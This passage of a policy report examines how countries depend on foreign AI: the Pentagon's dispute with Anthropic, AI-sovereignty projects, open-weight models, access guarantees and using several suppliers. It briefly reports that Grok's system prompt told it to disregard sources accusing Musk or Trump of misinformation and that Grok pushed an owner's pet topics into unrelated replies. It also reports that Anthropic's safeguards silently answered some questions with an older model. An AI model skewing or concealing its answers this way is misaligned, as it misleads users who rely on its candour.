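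The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds limits into its product. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

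The two courts also stressed different facts about how much control a maker keeps. Lin stressed that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its two restrictions on an installed model, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model beforehand. Both are true. Like a ministry with downloaded weights, the Pentagon had a copy that nobody could take back, but Anthropic had shaped that copy and would also shape the next one.

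The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

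### Should a company have a veto?

The government's case rests partly on democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, which make military decisions and write the laws that limit them, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement; if so, the dispute was about who decides rather than what the Pentagon planned to do.

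There is also a practical concern. Michael said Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which would be useless against an incoming missile. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

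Anthropic argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit because Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. When people had to analyse those records, an agency could follow only a limited number of targets, but a model could analyse everyone's. Anthropic also said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that the company knew the model's failures better than its customers did. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

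Anthropic's argument about surveillance is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker reason for a company to hold a permanent veto. Until Congress acts, the company's refusal may be one of the few existing limits. Forcing a supplier to accept every lawful use also goes further than switching suppliers, which Hegseth could have done. Lin's main objection was that Hegseth and Trump had also punished the company.

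A company's refusal protects people only if its rivals refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Forethought recommends that governments put rules against misuse in their AI contracts and buy military AI from several companies. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because having several suppliers keeps any one company from exploiting the army's dependence on it but also lets a leader choose the most obedient one.

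In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes from the Pentagon dispute and the June export order that the government will in practice decide which models and uses are too dangerous. He wrote that before either of the main rulings, and Lin's ruling has since limited how the government can punish a company that disagrees.

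People outside the United States had little to gain from either side. Anthropic defended a restriction on mass surveillance of Americans. According to Lin's ruling, its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive hacking, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A patient in the health ministry's country would be a foreigner under both the company's rules and the government's.

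### Owners who change the answers

Governments aren't alone in putting pressure on a model's maker. Elon Musk's company xAI has provided most of the documented cases of an owner's views showing up in a model. Besides Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions in July 2025, there were at least three that year:

- In February, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation, told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the line.
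- In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts.
- In July, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his frequent themes.

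The third case is the clearest evidence of an owner's influence, because Musk announced the change himself. The others could be the work of employees guessing what he wanted, and the searches could also be an accident of training. *The New York Times*, in "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image" (2025), put political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, so even a determined owner has only rough control over a model's politics.

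Outsiders caught these changes quickly because Grok answers in public on X, Musk's social network. They would have been much less likely to notice a change in a model that writes private memos for officials. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that staff in every branch of the American government now use the same few models for research and first drafts. A model that slightly favoured one policy option could influence both the people who propose a law and those who are supposed to scrutinise it.

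Officials could also press a maker to change its model's answers. Dillingham and colleagues cite a precedent from social media, where the Biden administration pressed companies to take down posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without ruling on whether the pressure was constitutional.

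### Who controls the company

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public describes an attempt to limit what any one owner can do. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Its new shareholders have almost no say in how it is run.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

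This arrangement separates the founders' votes from their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the seven together owned 10% of Anthropic (an invented figure), they would keep 2% after their donations and still cast 50.1% of the votes. They lose that control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

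The structure makes it harder than at xAI for one person to change a model to suit his own opinions, since the founders share a vote and don't choose most of the board. It also protects the company from investors who might want it to drop its restrictions for a contract. But it leaves a great deal of power with seven founders and a few trustees, and customers have no vote. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

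A company's share structure does not protect it from its own government. Neither the Pentagon's designation nor the export order in June depended on who owned Anthropic, so a state that relied on the company's models and studied only its shareholders would not have foreseen either.

### What exports of facial recognition show

Facial recognition, an older AI technology, gives some evidence of how governments use imported AI on their own people. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, covers 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American companies made 128.

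The economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import facial recognition from China. To check whether these countries simply buy more of everything from China, or want facial recognition from any seller, the study also looked at Chinese exports of other advanced technologies and at American AI exports. Autocracies and weak democracies were not more likely than mature democracies to import either.

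These countries imported more of it in years of domestic unrest, and the imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. That doesn't prove the cameras caused the decline, since a government planning a crackdown might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. Counting deals also gives a small pilot project the same weight as a national network, and it misses secret deals.

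The same economists found stronger evidence inside China, where the technology was developed domestically. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), they compared local records of unrest with government purchases. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition, and places that bought more had less unrest afterwards. Companies that won the contracts later developed more new products, including commercial ones. Chinese authorities used their independence from foreign suppliers to tighten control over their own citizens.

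Language models could help such a government by reading messages, much as facial recognition helps it identify people. The study of exports therefore gives some reason to expect demand for them from governments that fear protests. It doesn't show that Chinese language models make a country less democratic, or that autocracies will prefer them. Facial recognition has fewer uses than a language model, which can help a protester write a leaflet as well as help the police find the author. Police forces also usually buy facial recognition as a system with cameras and maintenance, whereas a government can download a language model without signing a deal, so a similar study of language models would miss many of the governments that use them.

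### Restricting access or releasing the weights

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026) argued that restricting the most capable models concentrates power in a few companies and American agencies. One of its examples is Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic's safeguards had an older model answer some questions about distillation without telling the user. Researchers protested, and the company apologised and made the switch visible two days later. Anthropic had a security reason for the safeguard, but users couldn't object to a restriction they didn't know about.

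The think tank also doubts that restrictions work for long, citing an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. It would rather put the effort into repairing vulnerable software. That is a sensible response to hacking, but it does much less for people whose own government wants to read their messages, because repairs wouldn't stop a ministry from analysing records it already holds.

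The opposite worry is that open release also helps autocrats, and a case OpenAI found in February 2025 illustrates it. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to help write and debug code for a surveillance tool. The tool's makers said it was meant to collect posts about protests in Western countries and report them to the Chinese authorities, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta could not cut off access to Llama as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT, because the weights were already released.

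Open release gives a government and its critics the same model, but the side with more computing power can run more copies of it and so gains more power from it. If a security service has 10,000 suitable chips and a human rights group has 10, the service can use the model to read roughly a thousand times as much text. The group is still better off than if only the service had the model, and it might have no access to a closed model unless the maker allowed it. But when the weights are open, no outside company can deny the security service access to the model.

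As a middle option, Forethought suggests giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. A state that depends on a foreign closed model can't arrange this without the maker's agreement. With an open-weight or domestic model, a parliament, a court and an audit office could each have its own copy, provided the government doesn't control the budget for the computers that run these copies.

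## What countries can do to depend less

Most governments that worry about foreign AI have started by paying for some of their own. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports 184 "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries and the European Union by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. CNAS defines these as government-backed, publicly funded efforts to build up a country's computing power, models or data. The projects range from a $4 million computing centre for African researchers in Cape Town to a $3.5 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi.

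A government can also run foreign open-weight models on its own computers, build a model with other countries, negotiate for guaranteed access, or buy from several suppliers.

### National models and data centres

The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. Outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Even these figures overstate actual spending, because CNAS counts announced plans as well as money already spent.

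CNAS counted a foreign partner in about 70% of the projects in April and a little over 60% in August. The fall may mean that countries are relying less on foreigners, or only that they are naming their partners less often, since CNAS can count only disclosed partners. In August, four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners involved an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

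A country that owns its data centres would feel an American ban on AI exports later than one that rents cloud services, perhaps by a few years. A rented service could stop the same day, while chips the country already owned would keep working. The ban would affect it when it needed spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips. CNAS concludes that building data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves a country's dependence to another layer of American technology, which slightly understates the value of this delay.

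The UAE has spent heavily to get close to the frontier of American AI. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, Woodward and Rogoyski write, and has agreed with Washington on a campus of data centres that would draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, which gave Washington the kind of leverage that sovereign AI ought to reduce.

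India has spent far less, and with a different aim. In 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of roughly $1.2 billion over five years. The programme gives researchers and companies subsidised time on several providers' computers, runs a national collection of datasets, and funds Indian-language models such as Sarvam's. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, calls the result a hybrid, in which Indian officials decide who gets computing power and on what terms, but American chips and software remain central. If the US cut off access, Indian users of ChatGPT would be hurt as much as anyone else, but a Tamil voice assistant built on Sarvam's model could keep running.

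Most national model projects adapt someone else's model. Of the 25 that disclose their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. About 40% of all model projects train from scratch, which costs more but leaves no foreign company's post-training in the weights. All of these lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

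One of the larger national models is A.X K1, which a group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom built for Korean. It has 519 billion weights, and the main stage of training took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, that stage cost at most about $8 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would have added a lot to this, but a rich country can afford a model of this kind.

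A weaker model can be good enough for a narrow job. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the open Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

Training a frontier model is much more expensive. In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive single training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, not counting staff. They extrapolated from past growth, so the later figure is very uncertain. A country could save a lot by waiting. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months. By 2028, after three halvings, a country could match a 2026 frontier model with an eighth of the computing power, worth about $140 million at 2026 prices, but its model would be two years behind the leaders.

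### What companies sell as sovereignty

American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, sell products to meet the demand for AI sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), found that these products give a country more control over its data and machines, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" its dependence on the seller.

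The cloud products differ mainly in who runs the machines:

- The American company runs them, but keeps the data in the country and may let the customer hold the encryption keys. Amazon, like Microsoft, promises to fight any order to suspend its European services in court, which amounts to admitting that Washington could issue one.
- A local company runs them using American technology. In France, S3NS does this with Google's cloud software, and the French defence group Thales owns most of it. The arrangement aims to put data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act, though S3NS still builds on Google's technology.
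- The customer or a local contractor runs them inside a secure building, cut off from the seller's network and sometimes from the internet. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main buyers.

If the health ministry mostly worries about patients' records leaving the country, any of these would help somewhat, though encryption keys protect stored files better than they protect questions sent to the model. If it worries about another order like the one in June 2026, only a disconnected system would reliably keep working the next day. Even that is uncertain, because Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

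OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, had 18 known partnerships by June 2026. It offers a version of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and public services, and sometimes a data centre on the country's own soil. Governments can't inspect the model or keep a copy of its weights. OpenAI can also shelve a project on its own initiative, as it did with its British data centre.

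Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that some of these products have given local developers their first proper access to AI chips. But each American seller's most obvious rival is another American company, so a government that switches between them is still exposed to decisions made in Washington.

### Running open-weight models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly every country should give up on training frontier models and buy a set of cheaper capabilities instead. They describe their cost figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

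| What the country pays for | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative work | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Adapting open-weight models to national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | The market ignoring local needs |
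| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |

The hardware needed for Kimi K3 gives a rough check on the largest item. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. According to *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter AI Central, Mistral recently borrowed $830 million against 13,800 Nvidia chips. That is about $60,000 per chip, so 64 would cost a little under $4 million. A national health service would need many such sets to answer everyone at busy times, plus spares in another building, electricity and engineers. A total in the tens of millions looks plausible.

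Running a downloaded model on its own computers is the cheapest way for a country to stop a foreign company or government from switching off the service or reading the questions people send it. The country still depends on foreign chips, and the model still contains whatever its maker trained into the weights.

How much worse the answers would be depends on the task. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI measured the gap for hacking. Besides testing models on browser flaws, they had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

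The gap was large but closing. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, had reached only step 11 on the same network, and on the browser test it scored 24%, compared with Kimi K3's 32%. These are preliminary results from a few tests. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the American models again ran without their usual safeguards. The results are also weak evidence of how the models compare at other work, such as everyday chat, where Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders.

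Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open models were more than six months behind closed ones, though only three months behind in some abilities. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and the Stimson Center estimated six to nine months. These estimates all came before Kimi K3, which probably narrowed the gap for ordinary work. They also compare open models only with the closed models that companies have released, and the companies may have better unreleased ones.

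An eight-month gap may not matter much to the ministry, since a model that could explain a prescription well in March can still do so in November. But it could matter a great deal to a cyber-defence agency.

A country can't be sure of getting the next open-weight model. A company may publish its weights to win users and stop once it has them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for closed weights as open models become more dangerous, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. The Chinese government could use its draft export controls to hold back later versions. US officials have also debated restricting Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, 179 technology founders and companies asked officials to distinguish between models operated by a foreign company and copies downloaded to American machines.

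Woodward and Rogoyski say a country should keep model weights on its own disks and have enough computers to run them, because a download site can close as easily as an online service. Hugging Face, one such site, is run by an American company.

### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, think middle-sized countries could build frontier AI models if they shared the cost. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it doesn't. If ten countries split a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million.

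Their project would have a few main sites. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and would probably license the finished model, though the founding members could decide to publish the weights. Appointed leaders would make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The researchers want the project to specialise in reliable AI, which they think hospitals and banks need and the leading companies neglect.

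They argue that much of what the project needs already exists. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes anyone who was born in Canada or France and has spent twenty years in California, so it shows how many researchers the project might try to recruit, not how many it has. And all five gigafactories together would have about 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report are already at a single site belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

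Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle-sized countries, takes the idea seriously but thinks its supporters underestimate its cost. According to Reed's summary of a podcast interview, he has put it at about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. They could afford that, but it is more than half of the EU institutions' total annual spending.

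Abecassis and colleagues have a much smaller sum in mind, in the tens of billions for the necessary infrastructure. They hope that better methods can replace some of the spending, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier cheaply but remained behind it. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, similarly suggests that middle powers look for breakthroughs in other kinds of AI, such as AI for robots. This could work, but a country can't plan a national health service around breakthroughs that may not come.

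Abecassis and colleagues mention Airbus as a precedent, but European governments set it up in 1970 and it didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. They recognize that the project would have to move much faster. The EU's present effort is more modest. AI Central reports that in June 2026 the European Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, and granted the group up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. The model should have 400 billion weights, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

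Keeping such a coalition together may be harder than funding it. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June suspension, Leicht (2026) predicts that Washington would try to break it up by offering members separate deals. Britain, for example, might get new data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably stay in, because they depend on the United States for their security. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and have them commit most of the money and computers in advance so that no member could easily take its share back. He says readers can take his essay as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work.

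The United States could also refuse to sell the project chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it American. If the project succeeded anyway, neither the United States nor China could switch off the model, but each member would depend on the others. The researchers think members' different interests would make it hard for the project to withhold its model from anyone. Those differences would also make it hard for members to agree on what to build.

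Countries can also cooperate while pooling less. In April 2026, the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, announced Project Tapestry. Participants would train a shared open model without putting their data or computers in one place, and each could then adapt it. This would avoid some arguments about control, but the announcement describes a long-term vision, not a working model. Governments could also agree on common rules for buying AI and use their combined purchasing power to support a third set of suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held in June, warns that these governments would have trouble acting together and that Washington might see their group as a threat.

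### What would make a promise of access credible?

A country that can't replace American models might try to get the US government to promise continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the kind of assurance that countries seek for energy and weapons supplies: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies, and some remedy if access stops. The promise would cost little money, but the US government might want concessions in return.

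No such promise exists yet. The G7 summit at Evian didn't produce one, and the "trusted partners" that Washington exempted in June were American. The order also applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had reportedly been testing the models, according to the newsletter Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. If Washington didn't exempt a close ally's safety testers, a hospital in Portugal could hardly expect an exemption.

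Chavez had pointed out the problem four months before the order. The Trump administration was already offering countries "sovereign AI" built from American technology, which let them decide how to set up and govern their systems but didn't guarantee uninterrupted access. He suggested that Washington specify when it could suspend a service, and let customers move their systems to another supplier if US policy changed.

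Clear terms would help, but a president can usually withdraw a promise. A treaty or a law would be harder to undo, though most laws of this kind have exceptions for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. A contract with the AI company can't bind the US government, but the ministry could still use one to get notice of price rises, help with moving its data, and a refund if the service stops.

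The most credible guarantee would be a copy of the model. If the ministry had a licensed closed model on a disconnected system at home, nobody abroad could switch it off, just as Anthropic couldn't reach the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed. But the company would risk someone abroad stealing its most valuable file, and Washington would probably have to approve the export. Only close allies are likely to get such a deal, and probably not for the newest models.

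A Stanford FSI memo concludes that without trust, a promise matters less than what each side could do to the other. The Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. India and Brazil have leverage because American companies want India's data and Brazil's cheap energy. The memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the other side will then look for alternatives. It is also unclear what a country without such leverage could offer.

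The EU can use access to its market as leverage. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, restrict a model or take it off the European market. This is a threat to a company that breaks the rules, but Anthropic broke none of them by obeying an American order. Banning American models in response to a cut-off would also leave Europeans without those models, which is what they had feared.

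Another European law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, seems closer to the problem. In force since the end of 2023, it lets the EU restrict trade, investment and public contracts when a foreign country uses economic pressure to change European policy. But it probably wouldn't have covered the June order, because Washington wasn't trying to do that. Leicht describes the allies as collateral damage of American domestic policy, and a threat of retaliation doesn't deter a government that isn't considering how its actions affect them. The EU could probably use its market power more effectively by making smaller demands. For example, it could buy only from companies that agree to notice periods and help with switching.

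Some people want to make the dependence mutual. Leicht's preferred strategy, in Reed's summary, is for allies to supply what American AI companies need, including data centres, in return for access to their models. A country that hosts a large American data centre could cut off the centre's power, which gives the country some leverage. The company could move the work elsewhere, but that would be slow and expensive while chips and electricity are scarce.

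The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this approach, arguing in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American labs would lead to further capture. Britain's experience gives her some support. ECFR says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, despite their special relationship. But Caffarra's objection is weaker for the many countries without a realistic alternative.

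### When a second supplier helps

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model ready at home. They also want critical services to practise switching regularly. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told the country's security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep control of the systems that run them.

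How much a second supplier helps depends on which country it is in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year any one company has a 10% chance of withdrawing its service for its own reasons, and a given government has a 5% chance of cutting off all its companies' foreign customers. Suppose also that these events are independent.

| The ministry's suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
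|---|---|
| One American company | 14.5% |
| Two American companies | 6.0% |
| Three American companies | 5.1% |
| One American company and one from elsewhere | 2.1% |

A second American supplier protects a ministry well against one supplier's bankruptcy or technical failure. A third hardly helps, because most of the remaining risk is that the US government will order American companies to cut the ministry off. A supplier from another country helps protect against both such an order and the failure of a single supplier.

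The benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the risks aren't fully independent. A war over Taiwan could lead both Washington and Beijing to restrict exports in the same week, and it would make chips scarce for everyone. The ministry also couldn't sensibly send patients' questions to a server in Beijing. It would more likely choose Mistral as its second supplier, or run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

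A ministry that uses two models may not notice that they share a weak point. If it reaches an American and a French model through the same American cloud company, one order to that company could cut off both.

### Is full independence worth the money?

Most specialists think a country that tried to produce all its own AI would waste its money. No country has managed it, and even the United States needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants governments to decide which parts of the system they need to control, instead of choosing between a fully national system and a fully open one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can keep some freedom to choose if they work together.

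Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a poor country would almost certainly get more security for its money by fixing unpatched software and weak passwords, which are still how attackers mostly get in, than by training a model. They also agree with the Tony Blair Institute that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI that is available. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a responsible government shouldn't go without frontier models, because there is a decent chance it will need them for something important. A country that made its companies use a weaker national model would lose some productivity every day to protect itself against being cut off from foreign models, which might never happen.

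Protectionism is another concern. The European Commission now scores cloud suppliers partly on how little they depend on technology from outside the EU. Chavez thinks some rules like this respond to real security risks, while others mainly keep foreign companies out. He has worked for Google and Microsoft, which such rules would hurt, but governments have long called trade barriers security measures.

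Leicht thinks any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own models, whatever the cost, if the best ones come to give their owners a decisive military and economic advantage and Washington stays as unpredictable as it was in June. Partial control, such as a national data centre, might even do harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* warns that it can give governments a false sense of security while the companies keep their leverage.

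Much of this disagreement is about how far the best models will pull ahead of the rest. If open-weight models stay within a year of the frontier, a country can get most of what it needs by paying for some computers and engineers. If the gap grows to several years, those models may still be good enough for its hospitals but not for its cyber-defences. Governments can decide service by service whether they need the best models. Stanford FSI says many have yet to work out which uses need frontier AI and which don't.

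Even a cheap fallback isn't worth having for every service. In the invented ministry example, keeping a second model ready costs €3 million a year and leaves the ministry €17 million better off in a year when the first supplier disappears. On that benefit alone, the second model would be worth its cost only if the chance of a cut-off were above 15% a year. The ministry could also use it to bargain for a lower price every year, which might justify the cost by itself. For a system that sends out ambulances, where a week's failure could kill people, a fallback would be worth paying for even if the chance of a cut-off were well below 1% a year.
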